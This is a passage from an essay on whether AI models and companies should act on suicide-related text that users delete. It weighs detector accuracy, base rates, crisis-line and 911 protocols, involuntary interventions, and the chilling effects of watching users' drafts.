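For *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) collected text that young people typed in any app, including messages, searches and notes. They then tested a specially made list of words and phrases on 171,468 entries from 22 participants. Human raters had labelled 749 of these entries (0.44%) as related to suicide. The list caught 86% of the 749, but only 57% of the entries it flagged were related to suicide. GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated language model, also caught 86%,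 but only 36% of the entries it flagged were related to suicide.

These figures imply that the word list wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of the entries unrelated to suicide. Even so, more than four in ten of its flags were false alarms, because unrelated entries were so much more common. The list performed considerably worse in a younger group at lower risk, where only 0.06% of entries concerned suicide.

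A text can also be about suicide without its writer being in danger. The researchers' staff read all 8,247 entries that the list had flagged in one group of participants, and judged 53% to be about suicide. Of those, an estimated 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, and others included insults and worries about friends. Only an estimated 14.5%, or about 8 in 100 of all flagged entries, expressed the writer's own genuine, current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. "Genuine" meant only that the writer didn't seem to be joking, and was not a clinical judgement of risk.

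A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o mini. It could use the surrounding conversation, which often shows whether a remark is a joke. But no model can recover a fact that is missing from both the text and its context, and in case A the only context is a request for a resignation letter.

Bloom and colleagues did not set out to compare the words that users erased with those they kept. No published study appears to have tested whether a despairing sentence is more or less likely to signal danger if its writer deletes it. Screenshots are another possible source of evidence, and *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* describes a study that uses them. But one screenshot of an unsent message doesn't show whether the person later sent it.

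Deleting such a sentence is evidence of danger only if people in danger do so more often than other people who type one. If 60% of people in danger would delete the sentence and 30% of the others would, a deletion doubles the odds of danger. If the percentages are reversed, it halves them. The research on ambivalence gives a reason to expect the first result, since a suicidal person may be torn about asking for help. But people who were joking or exaggerating also have a reason to delete what they typed. Until someone measures these rates, a company has no basis for treating the act of deletion as either a warning sign or reassurance.

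Researchers could test this directly by recruiting volunteers who agree to share their drafts, asking them the same day what they meant by a sample of deleted and sent sentences, and having clinicians assess their risk. The volunteers might type differently because they knew they were being recorded, and the researchers would need a plan for responding to anyone in danger.

### How many alarms would be false

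The following example uses invented figures to show the effect of a low base rate. Suppose a company searches deleted drafts to find people in acute danger, and each draft comes from a different person.

1. The company finds 1,000,000 deleted drafts that mention despair.
2. One in 1,000 comes from someone in acute danger, which makes 1,000 people.
3. A detector catches 80% of them. That gives 800 right alarms and leaves 200 people unnoticed.
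4. The detector wrongly flags 2% of the other 999,000 drafts, which gives 19,980 wrong alarms.

The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right:

800 ÷ (800 + 19,980) ≈ 3.85%.

There are 800 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones, or about 25 false alarms for every correct one. Responding to every alarm does more good than harm only if a response's average benefit to a person in danger is more than about 25 times its average harm to someone who is not.

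A real detector would probably be worse than the one in this example. Every draft in the pool already mentions despair, so a list of worrying words would not help much. The detector would have to separate people in acute danger from people who are sad, joking or quoting a song, and all of them may use the same phrases. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless drafts, the benefit would have to be about 125 times the harm.

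A gentle question passes this test more easily than a police visit. Suppose an unneeded question does one point of harm by annoying or embarrassing the user, and an unneeded police visit does 500, since it can frighten the user, expose them to their neighbours or employer, and occasionally lead to violence. Suppose also that preventing a death or serious injury is worth 10,000 points, and that a question prevents one for 1 in 100 people in danger, while a police visit does so for 1 in 10. The question is then worth an average of 100 points to a person in danger, which is 100 times the harm of a false alarm. The police visit is worth 1,000 points, which is only twice the harm of an unneeded visit.

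The table applies these invented values to four base rates, with the same detector each time.

| Share of writers in acute danger | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Positive predictive value | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the harm | Gentle question (100 times) | Police visit (2 times) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% | 250 | Not justified | Not justified |
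| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 19,980 | 3.85% | 25 | Justified | Not justified |
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 19,800 | 29% | 2.5 | Justified | Not justified |
| 1 in 10 | 80,000 | 18,000 | 82% | 0.2 | Justified | Justified |

The police visit is ten times as effective as the question, but it still fails at every base rate except the highest. This supports ranking responses by how intrusive they are. The result depends on the points assigned. For example, someone who valued a life at 100,000 points would send the police at a base rate of 1 in 100. Anyone who proposes such a policy therefore needs estimates of the base rate and of both kinds of harm, and nobody has published any of these for deleted drafts.

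The question fails at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and the base rate depends on which drafts the company scans. A company that scanned every deleted draft, including recipes and homework, would face a far lower base rate than one that scanned only drafts about despair. Crisis lines differ because their callers choose to contact them, but staff still have to decide what a caller's silence or sudden hang-up means.

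### The cost of reading and the value of an answer

The table leaves out the harm of having a deleted draft read, which defenders of the non-use view would put first. To find 800 people in danger, the company has to read the deleted drafts of a million people, nearly all of whom never set off an alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, asking the question helps the people in danger by 80,000 points and harms the others by 19,980. The net gain is about 60,000 points, or 0.06 points per draft. If having a deleted draft read harms a user by more than that, which is 6% of the harm of an unneeded question, the scheme does more harm than good. In practice the limit would be lower, because the company would have to read many other drafts to find the million that mention despair.

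Reading drafts does almost no harm if the company reads only those of people who have agreed to it, and the practice is then much easier to justify. The same is true of edited or retracted messages, which the user has already sent.

Asking also produces new evidence, an advantage the table does not show. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assistant asks all 20,780 flagged users whether they are thinking about suicide. Half of the 800 people in danger say yes, and so do 1% of the others, perhaps because they have such thoughts without being in acute danger. About 400 of the people who say yes are then in danger and about 200 are not, which raises the positive predictive value from 3.85% to about 67%, high enough for even a police visit to pass the test on the points above.

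It might not be necessary, though, because a user who has said yes can also say what help they would accept. The company would also be acting on something the user had chosen to send. It would still miss 600 of the 1,000 people in danger, because 200 never triggered an alarm and 400 did not say yes. A defender of the duty-to-help view could reasonably find that hard to accept. But sending the police to everyone flagged would mean 19,980 unneeded visits and would still miss 200 people.

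Case B passes the test far more easily than case A. Most people who ask whether they can take ibuprofen "with my lithium" presumably do take lithium, so the base rate is high. The reason for the edit hardly matters, because the two drugs interact whether the user removed the words out of embarrassment or to save space. If the assistant is wrong, the user reads a sentence of unneeded advice about a drug they don't take.

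In case C, the base rate is probably high as well, but *B*, the benefit of a correct alarm, might be negative if the partner reads the phone. A more accurate detector would not help with that, because the assistant would need to know who else can see the screen, which the deleted message doesn't show.

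## How crisis services treat people who hang up, fall silent or leave

Emergency services and crisis lines have long dealt with people who ask for help and then seem to change their minds. Some callers hang up before anyone answers, and some visitors to crisis chats mention suicide and then close the window. Staff have to decide whether to try to contact them again, often knowing much less than an assistant that has read a deleted message. Emergency services usually do try, while some crisis chats are set up so that staff see and keep as little information as possible.

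### Abandoned emergency calls

The Massachusetts State 911 Department's *Abandoned Wireless 9-1-1 Call Handling Protocol* (2019) requires staff at 911, the American emergency number, to process every call that reaches them as an emergency, even if the caller hangs up before anyone answers.

1. The call-taker redials the number.
2. If nobody answers, the call-taker leaves a voicemail. It says that 911 received a call from this number, and asks anyone with an emergency to call again, wait for an answer and give their location.
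3. If the phone has no voicemail, the call-taker waits about two minutes and tries again.
4. The call-taker decides whether there is an "exigent circumstance", roughly a situation in which a reasonable person would think immediate action necessary to prevent physical harm.
5. If there is, the call-taker asks the phone company for the subscriber's billing details and, if necessary, to "ping" the phone. If there isn't, the call-taker may turn to other waiting calls.

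A hang-up is therefore enough reason to contact the person, but not enough to trace them. This order is similar to the ranking of responses from least to most intrusive, where asking the person comes well before any step that overrides their wishes.

Staff handle silent calls differently because they can listen for signs that the caller may need help, such as whimpering, difficulty breathing or an angry conversation in the background. If they investigate and find that the call was accidental, the protocol says that sending someone is usually not prudent.

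Maine now lets 911 call-takers text people who abandon a mobile call. According to the State of Maine's *Text-from-911* (2025), a notice to call-takers dated 22 December, staff first call the person back. If nobody replies, they may send a pre-written text or write their own. Someone who can't safely speak may be able to answer a text, but the text also stays on the phone, where others could read it.

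### When calling back makes things worse

The European Emergency Number Association (EENA) considers the same problem for 112, Europe's emergency number, in *Emergency Silent, Hang-Up and Abandoned 112 Calls*. It defines a hang-up call as one in which the caller hangs up after the operator has spoken, and an abandoned call as one that ends before anyone answers. Either may come from someone who can't talk, such as a kidnapping victim or a witness to a robbery. EENA says emergency services should try to contact these callers, but warns that calling back may make their situation worse. Its solution is to let people reach emergency services by text and other silent means.

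The warning applies to case C, in which a user deletes "My partner hits me". If that user had called 911 and hung up, the partner might answer the return call or play a voicemail that begins "This is 9-1-1." A chatbot that mentions the deleted message could also alert the partner.

Unlike a call-taker who rings back, an assistant can often reply while the user is still typing. Two minutes later the partner may be holding the phone, so if the assistant raises the subject at all, it should do so while the user is active in the chat. A later notification could reach the partner, just as a returned call could, and would also show up on a locked screen.

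EENA also recommends storing the numbers of people who make silent or abandoned calls, because repeated calls can help staff recognise a real emergency. An assistant could similarly take three deleted messages about violence more seriously than one. But it would have to keep a record of what the user deleted, and in case C that record could be dangerous.

### Why people hang up

Hang-ups are common. *Beyond the Dial Tone*, a Measures for Justice report on emergency call data, cites estimates that Americans call 911 nearly 240 million times a year and that almost a third of those calls are hang-ups. EENA says that the vast majority of silent, hang-up and abandoned calls are not genuine emergencies.

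Calling back can still be worthwhile despite the low base rate, since a call takes little effort and usually does no harm. Sending a police car to every hang-up would be much harder to justify. American police departments differ in how they prioritise these calls, and Measures for Justice found that their records contain too little context to explain much about what led to the calls. If the meaning of a hang-up is still unclear after so many calls, companies should be cautious about claiming to know what a deletion means.

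People also hang up on crisis lines. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 American centres that answer calls, texts and online chats. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a July report by the US Congress's audit office, says that 460,264 calls reached the centres in September 2025 and staff answered about 90% of them. In the other 46,000 or so calls, the caller disconnected before anyone answered.

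Federal officials told GAO that people may disconnect because of a technical fault or because they have changed their minds about getting care at that moment. Officials in one state described a few people who call hundreds of times a week, often hanging up until they reach a particular staff member. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, as 988 was then called, warned iPhone users that opening another app could end their chat. Long waits probably lead some people to leave too, since the average wait for a reply to a text exceeded 12 minutes in the worst month. An AI assistant answers at once, so long waits can't explain why its users leave, but they may still close a chat by accident or because they have finished.

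### Crisis chats that see less

Live Helper Chat's *Helpline and Crisis Solution*, a guide to setting up that chat program for a helpline, lists as a requirement that "Agents should not see what the visitor is typing." This rules out typing previews, which could show a crisis counsellor the words that a visitor is too frightened to send. The guide also says that staff should see as little information about visitors as possible, and that the service should delete or anonymise chats after a set period.

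The guide recommends a setting called "Do not store what visitor is typing", but says only that the setting prevents storage. A helpline would need to check that it also turns off the live preview. The guide is one software maker's advice, and no large crisis chat service appears to have said publicly whether its counsellors can see unsent text.

Samaritans, a British charity that has run a helpline since 1953, put its webchat on its own website partly because some people distrusted big technology companies and others might have been put off by seeing a conversation with a Samaritan next to messages from friends and family. Its account of designing the webchat doesn't mention typing previews, which show text before the user sends it.

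People told Samaritans during its research that they needed a special button to hide the chat window, but when they tried the prototypes, they used the browser's ordinary controls. They also wanted to start writing before a volunteer was free. Samaritans doesn't say what happens to that first message if the person leaves before a volunteer arrives. Such a message is the closest thing in a crisis chat to an abandoned draft. The testers weren't in crisis, because the charity couldn't ethically recreate such distress in a laboratory, so people in danger might behave differently.

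Domestic violence services have a particular reason to delete what visitors write, since someone may be monitoring the visitor's device. Vera House's *Secure Chat Protocol and Best Practices* describes an American service whose software deletes a chat when the visitor closes it, or after five minutes without a message from them. Visitors see a warning about monitoring before the chat opens. Staff first ask, "Are you using a safe device?" and suggest another device or a phone call if the visitor is worried.

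Vera House accepts that some visitors will disclose violence and then disappear. Staff may find the lack of closure difficult, and under the protocol they should talk to a supervisor about it. Staff tell visitors about the five-minute rule, so a frightened person knows that closing the window will remove the conversation. The user in case C may expect the delete button to do the same.

But Vera House does keep some information. Staff ask for a name and date of birth, and enter details of the conversation in a database as they would after a phone call. They may also have to report child abuse. They send a message explaining this straight after the safety check, so that visitors can ask questions before they disclose anything. If a visitor then wrote "My partner hits our son" and closed the window, the chat would disappear but the reporting policy would still apply. An assistant could give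 a similar warning, but most of its users would see it while asking about something unrelated.

### Asking everyone about suicide

The 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation, even if the person has said nothing worrying. The Lifeline's guide to that policy, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, sets two questions, which counsellors can put in their own words. The first is whether the person has thought about suicide that day or in the few days before, and the second is whether they have already done something to hurt themselves that day. The guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or within the first five to seven messages of a chat.

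Asking everyone also protects privacy, because someone who sees the question can't tell from it what the person said. A partner who sees it will still learn that the person contacted a crisis line.

If the person has had thoughts of suicide, the counsellor assesses their desire to die, their intent, their capability, and anything that might hold them back. The risk is *imminent* if the counsellor believes that, without action, the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future. A counsellor might conclude this, for example, if the person says they want and intend to die and is able to act on it. The deleted sentence in case A, "I don't want to be here any more", expresses at most a desire to die. By itself, it would give a counsellor reason to ask more but wouldn't establish imminent risk.

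Even when the risk is imminent, the counsellor must look for the least invasive way to keep the person safe, such as a safety plan or a mobile team of mental health workers. An *involuntary intervention*, sending emergency services to someone who has not agreed to it, is a last resort. The policy allows it only if the person remains unwilling or unable to act for their own safety, or if a suicide attempt has already begun. In those cases the counsellor must request emergency services, with or without consent.

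A supervisor must review every request for emergency services, ideally within 72 hours. The review form has a question about whether staff tried to include the person's wishes, and a suggestion to find out whether the person has a psychiatric advance directive. The Lifeline therefore gives some weight to instructions people wrote when they were well, much as it would under the consent view.

The policy on last resorts grew partly out of failures to act. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) describes an earlier study in which researchers listened to calls during 2003 and 2004. A suicide attempt was in progress in 33 of them. Emergency services went to only six of those callers, and in ten cases the counsellor took no emergency action. Eight callers changed their minds about the attempt. These findings led the Lifeline to write guidelines for callers at imminent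 risk. Defenders of the duty-to-help view can fairly point out that people also die when crisis services hold back.

### People who leave before the assessment

Neither the 988 policy nor its guide has a specific rule for people who disconnect before the assessment, but the general rules settle the clearest cases. A caller who says they have taken a lethal dose of pills and then hangs up has an attempt in progress, so the counsellor must try to get help to them. If a caller hangs up without saying anything, the counsellor has no information to judge whether they are at imminent risk.

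Someone who says "I want to die" and disconnects falls between these cases. The counsellor hasn't established intent or capability and can no longer ask. Each centre writes its own detailed procedures, so the response may depend on which centre answered. Case C is similar, except that a user who deletes a message has usually not left the conversation.

The rules for later contact are clearer. The 988 Lifeline (2023) requires its centres to offer follow-up to everyone who confirms having had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours, but only people who consent receive it. Staff usually make the first follow-up call 24 to 72 hours after the original contact. If the person doesn't answer, staff should try at least three times, including at least once on a different day. They also ask in advance about the best times to call.

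Once someone has agreed to follow-up, crisis services treat an unanswered call as a reason to try again. But a person who hangs up before the counsellor asks for consent would not normally get a follow-up call. An assistant's terms could work the same way, with users agreeing that it may raise a subject again if they don't reply.

Follow-up is probably valuable, though the evidence relies on people's own accounts. In an earlier study, 80% of interviewed callers who had received follow-up said it had stopped them from killing themselves. Behavioral Health Link's *988’s Vital Missing Piece* reports that 91% of centres already provided follow-up in 2015, mostly without dedicated funding. It also says that no state or federal public dashboard reports on follow-up, so outsiders can't easily check how often centres offer it or how many people accept.

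### A signal given and not repeated

Before a 988 chat begins, the visitor fills in a short survey that asks about thoughts of suicide. A visitor can tick "yes" and then talk only about work. The user in case A does something similar. The important difference is that the 988 visitor knowingly gave the answer to a suicide prevention service.

Researchers compared the surveys with the transcripts of 1,034 chats that the Lifeline's network handled in 2015. In 869 of them, or 84%, the visitor had reported current or recent suicidal thoughts in the survey. Counsellors assessed the risk of suicide in 67.7% of those chats and did not assess it in the other 280 or so. The amount of information about risk in the transcripts also varied with the survey answer.

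These figures show that even a service that exists to respond to an early signal can leave it unexamined. They don't show how many visitors ticked something in the survey and then denied it in the chat. The researchers concluded that the network needed to do more to ensure that every chat included an assessment, and the present policy of asking everyone addresses that need.

A later "no" isn't always reliable either. In another study, researchers interviewed 26 patients who had reported no suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. Some said they had not been having such thoughts when they answered. Others said they had hidden their thoughts because they were afraid of what would happen if they disclosed them. More users would probably hide suicidal thoughts from an assistant known for calling the police.

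### How often help arrives without consent

The Lifeline's administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health, has said that less than 2% of calls involve contact with emergency services. Drapeau, who works for Vibrant, examined the figures behind this claim. At one group of centres, emergency services went out on 2.0% of almost two million calls between late 2019 and September 2023. Involuntary interventions occurred in 0.8% of all calls.

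The share is far higher among people counsellors judge at imminent risk. The table combines Drapeau's figures with those from *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016), an earlier study of imminent-risk calls at eight centres.

| Source of the calls | Imminent-risk calls | Emergency services sent with agreement | Sent without agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centres reporting risk data, 2019–2023 | 66,209 | 25.3% | 24.8% |
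| National backup centres, 2019–2023 | 37,924 | 26.7% | 19.2% |
| Eight centres, 2012 | 491 | 19.1% | 24.6% |
| Calls from someone worried about another person, April–September 2021 | 4,649 | 16.0% | 28.3% |

A person judged to be at imminent risk has roughly a one in four chance of an involuntary intervention, so the figure of 2% might reassure someone deciding whether to call more than it should. If the rate of 0.8% still held in September 2025, when centres answered about 414,000 calls, there would have been about 3,450 involuntary interventions that month.

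The percentages are approximate. Centres counted imminent-risk calls and dispatches separately, so some dispatches may have followed calls that nobody recorded as imminent risk. Some centres skipped months or submitted conflicting figures. Practice also seems to vary widely. In a sample from 2007, one centre sent emergency services for 0.5% of calls and another for 8.5%. Differences between their callers may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

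A company that wrote one rule for its assistant could avoid the differences between individual counsellors, but it would repeat any mistake in the rule with every user. Imminent risk is also hard to define precisely. Drapeau cites the argument that suicide risk changes from minute to minute, which makes any prediction of imminent suicide "illusory".

Far more people fear these interventions than experience them. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that contacting 988 would bring the police, and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. A company that let its assistant call the emergency services should expect similar fears among its users, including many who would never be in danger.

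### What callers and critics say

People who complete a call to the Lifeline mostly speak well of it. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called one of 12 centres in 2020 or 2021. Of these, 97.7% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done a little or a lot to stop them from killing themselves. But 40.8% had suicidal thoughts again before the interview, which took place an average of 13 days after the call.

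Callers were more positive about the call if they thought the counsellor had listened, treated them as a partner and helped them talk about suicide. Those who rated their counsellors highly were also less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call. A grateful caller may rate everything highly, so this doesn't prove that the counsellors' methods caused the improvement. The findings do suggest that callers can welcome direct questions about suicide from a counsellor who listens well.

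The sample leaves out the callers most relevant to this subject. Counsellors invited callers to take part at the end of the call, so anyone who hung up early was missing. They did not invite callers who needed emergency services, so the study provides almost no evidence about involuntary intervention. They may also have favoured callers whose conversations had gone well. The study had no comparison group, and nobody can be sure what the callers would have done without the call.

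The researchers excluded fourteen callers whom counsellors had identified as suicidal but who told the interviewer that they had not been suicidal at the time. The counsellors may have been wrong, or the callers may no longer have wanted to say that they had been suicidal. The study can't show which, even though a trained person had spoken to each of them.

In *The Problem With 988* (2024), Trans Lifeline, a hotline run by transgender people, calls for an end to all interventions without consent and for more spending on support that people choose. It draws on its own survey and interviews with people who have sought help, along with existing research and hotlines' policy documents. This kind of evidence can describe harms that Gould and colleagues' sample was bound to miss. But neither this evidence nor the 988 Lifeline's figures on how often it sends help can show how many people would have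 died without an involuntary intervention.

Other critics doubt that the written safeguards work. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, quotes Stohlmann-Rainey, who has supervised a crisis line, as saying that a frightened call-taker can ring the police at any time with few consequences, and that the Lifeline may never find out. The current policy requires a review afterwards but only recommends that counsellors get a supervisor's approval first. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact does require a person to review the case before any alert goes out, though the alert goes to a friend rather than the police.

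### An assistant nobody contacted for help

The 988 guide justifies asking everyone about suicide at the start on the grounds that they have contacted a suicide prevention service. That reason doesn't apply to someone who asks a general assistant for a resignation letter. The practice suits a general assistant poorly, because it would put the question to hundreds of millions of people who came for things like recipes and computer code. It better suits a companion app that invites people to confide in it, where a routine question early on would also avoid singling out users who had deleted something.

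The first steps of the emergency protocols carry over better to AI assistants, at least for sent messages. If a user discloses danger and then takes it back, a brief, private attempt to make contact is reasonable, provided that it doesn't expose them. A company may hold a user's name, payment details and approximate location, but that doesn't make one deleted sentence an exigent circumstance that would justify tracing them.

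The Lifeline faces a version of the assistant's problem on its comments page. 988 Lifeline's *988 Feedback* tells people not to use its email form for crisis counselling. It also warns that if a message reveals an imminent risk of suicide or harm, staff may take steps that include contacting the emergency services. The service may therefore act on a message from someone who came to give an opinion. But the warning appears on the form, and the person has to press "send". A company could put a similar warning beside its message box, but to cover abandoned drafts it would have to say that it may act on text the user never sends. Many people would then stop using the box for anything private.

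A project in New Zealand went further and looked for people who had not asked for help. *Exploring Counselor Practices and Risk Assessment in a Proactive Digital Intervention* describes Live For Tomorrow, a charity that used an algorithm to search Instagram for hashtags such as #depressed and #suicidal. Counsellors then messaged the people who had used them and offered to listen. This shows that counsellors can approach people uninvited if they do it gently and say who they are. But these young people had posted publicly about their distress under searchable hashtags, which is close to the opposite of deleting it.

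Third-party calls are another case in which the person at risk has contacted nobody. The Lifeline tells its centres to try to reach that person directly. Even so, the table shows that emergency services are sent on these calls more often without the person's agreement than with it. One likely reason is that it is hard to get consent from someone who isn't in the conversation. An assistant that sent a case to outside staff without first speaking to the user would create the same difficulty.

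Human conversation also takes a lot of staff time. The average 988 text exchange lasts 53 minutes. About 1.35 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, and spending that long with each of them would take nearly 30,000 full-time counsellors. Most users would have to be referred to existing services, which already struggle to hire and keep staff.

The easiest practice for AI assistants to adopt is keeping unsent text from whoever is replying. If a guide advises helplines not to watch visitors type, a general chatbot has even less reason to watch. A defender of the duty-to-help view could answer that helplines don't need to look because their counsellors will ask about suicide anyway. That is a fair objection in case A, where nobody may ever ask. A company could partly address it without reading drafts, by making human help easy to find in the assistant and responding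 well when users do send a message about suicide.

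## Whether people write differently when their drafts are watched

Users who learn that an assistant reads what they delete may stop trying out sentences in the message box, leaving it fewer drafts to act on. They may also hold back in the messages they send. Richards's theory of intellectual privacy predicts this caution, but the size of the effect is harder to estimate because the best studies concern web searches and reading, and nobody has measured it for drafts.

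### The discovery that agents could read unsent text

On 25 November 2018, the journalist Tom Scocca asked a company's chat agent about an accessory and got an answer with a product link one second after pressing "Enter". In Hmm Daily's *Customer service chats are watching you type before you hit enter* (2018), he recalls rewording his question before sending it and concludes that the agent must have read both versions. He doubted that the product was right for him, but by then he only wanted to leave the chat. He asks why companies give customers a "fake" send button while secretly transmitting what they type.

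Gizmodo's *Be Warned* spread the story and added an account from a reader whose mattress company had answered a message he hadn't sent. Make Tech Easier's *Some Online Help Agents Are Watching You Type in Chat* reproduces part of that chat, in which the customer calls the practice "Creepy at the least". In a forum thread also titled *Be Warned*, started by a user called guest (2018), one member didn't mind, writing that the practice was common knowledge and adding, "Ask me if I care."

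Gizmodo advised readers to write their messages in another document and paste them into the chat box. More recently, the security company Kaspersky told people never to type anything into a chat box that they aren't prepared to send. Customers who follow either piece of advice give the agent no draft to read, but nobody seems to have counted how many do.

### What vendors advise agents to hide

Some vendors advertise access to deleted words as a benefit. WhosOn's *Chat preview* says that agents can identify a customer's "real mood" by seeing what the customer deletes as well as sends. The company gives no evidence for this, and the research on deletions gives little reason to believe it.

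WhosOn's *The etiquette around visitor typing previews* also advises agents not to reveal what they have seen. They should wait until the customer presses "send" before typing a reply, and should answer only the message the customer sent, because anything else comes across as "creepy". If a customer types abuse, deletes it and sends something calmer, the agent should respond with extra empathy and tell a supervisor, who can then watch the chat or take it over. The customer doesn't find out that the deleted text affected the agent's reply or that the agent told a supervisor about it.

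This etiquette also makes the feature harder to detect. Kaspersky suggests typing a message, waiting 15 seconds without sending it, and seeing whether the agent starts to reply. An agent trained to follow WhosOn's rule would not start to reply, so the customer might wrongly conclude that nobody was reading.

Smart Customer Service's *Agents Can See What Customers Type in Live Chats* suggests instead that customers may appreciate fast replies more if companies are open about how they achieve them. People do keep typing naturally while they don't know they are being watched. But Scocca worked out what was happening from one suspiciously fast answer, and if an assistant had hundreds of millions of users, many of them could notice too.

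### Searching and reading after the Snowden revelations

The best evidence on *chilling effects*, in which people avoid lawful activities because someone may be watching, comes from comparing what people did online before and after June 2013. That month, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting data from large internet companies through a programme called PRISM.

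Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, took 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a US government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average views of the whole set fell from about 2.78 million a month before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%. To separate a sudden change from a gradual one, Penney fitted this equation to 32 months of data:

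*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × time since intervention + ε

*Y*ₜ is the number of views in month *t*, and ε is random error. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the trend before June 2013. β₂ is the immediate jump or drop, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

Views immediately dropped by 995,085, about a third of May's total. But wars in Gaza had drawn huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in two of the months. Excluding that article, views dropped by 693,617, or 24%, and the trend changed from a rise of 41,421 views a month to a fall of 26,092 a month.

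Surveillance can't explain all of this, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that June, which leaves a difference of roughly 9 percentage points. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, and that may account for some of the difference. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint.

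A study of Google searches found a smaller effect. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker reports that US searches fell by about 5% for terms that raters thought could get them into trouble with the government.

### Evidence that people forget or accept monitoring

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* found much less change in what Americans did to protect their privacy between May 2013 and January 2014. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23% but were back to normal by the second week. Use of Tor, which hides people's browsing, rose by up to 10%, and only in weeks three to five. The birth of Prince George that July attracted far more searches on Microsoft's Bing than the surveillance program PRISM did.

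These results are compatible with Penney's because the studies measured different things. Someone can avoid an awkward search without reading about privacy or installing anything. Users could therefore be holding back even if a company sees no complaints and no change in their privacy settings.

Evidence about writing is closer to the subject but weaker. *Smart technology in the classroom* (2020) describes a survey in which all the students said that surveillance by their institution influenced their writing style and range of topics. Students who didn't know exactly what the institution monitored also regulated themselves a great deal, so vagueness about monitoring may not keep people candid. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) describes his research on people who knew he was monitoring their social media. Some posted less often, expressed fewer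 emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language. The essay gives no figures, but a loss of emotional language could make it much harder for an assistant to detect distress.

### What people tell chatbots and what they hold back

No published study appears to have compared what chatbot users disclose when told that the assistant may report what they write with what others disclose when told that it won't. Surveys show that many people confide in chatbots despite doubts about privacy. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their own would stay private. Nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT anyway.

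DuckDuckGo's *Survey* found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo, which markets itself on privacy, ran the survey. Some of that openness may depend on ignorance. According to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026), most of the 1,944 respondents did not know that most services train on their conversations by default.

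Other surveys suggest more caution. In Malwarebytes' *90% of people don’t trust AI with their data*, 88% said they do not freely share personal information with AI tools, and 43% said they had stopped using ChatGPT over privacy. Malwarebytes sells security software, and its respondents may worry more than most people. Around the same time, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

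Surveys of chatbot users leave out anyone whom monitoring has already put off, so rising use doesn't show that monitoring has no effect. *'AI is from the devil.'*, a survey of 422 people, found that chatbot users generally had fewer privacy concerns than non-users.

People seem to care more about what happens to their words than about whether software processes them. In *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 people to judge descriptions of chatbot studies. Participants were less willing to join if the researchers would keep the data for longer or share it more widely, but more willing if the data would train or personalise a model. These were hypothetical choices about research, so they are only a rough guide to what people would do in a private chat.

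Reporting to the authorities is probably the strongest deterrent, since fear of the police already puts some people off crisis lines. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 21.3% of 202 people said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. When participants ranked possible replies to a message about suicide, they were most clearly divided over an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. A volunteer quoted in *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* guessed that about 75% of high-risk texters stop replying when staff ask for details such as a surname or postcode. The volunteer warned against treating this number as data, but even a much lower figure would be serious.

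People might be more open if they could reliably take their words back. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people on a sensitive topic, and some could edit their transcripts afterwards. Those who edited with an AI's help revealed less identifying information, with no loss of data quality. The experiment didn't test whether people say more in the first place when they know they can edit later. If they do, an assistant that acts on deleted text would weaken one of people's reasons for being willing to talk to it.

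Holding back is also hard on the writer. *The Words That Can't Be Shared* (2026) cites research that suppressing thoughts takes effort and can leave people preoccupied with them. Someone who types an angry or despairing sentence and then erases it may get some relief from typing it. They would lose that relief if they no longer felt safe typing there.

### Unexpected uses of signs of distress

The charity Samaritans launched an app called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. It scanned the tweets of everyone its users followed on Twitter, without asking or telling the people who wrote them. When it found a phrase such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to", it emailed the user and suggested ways to help.

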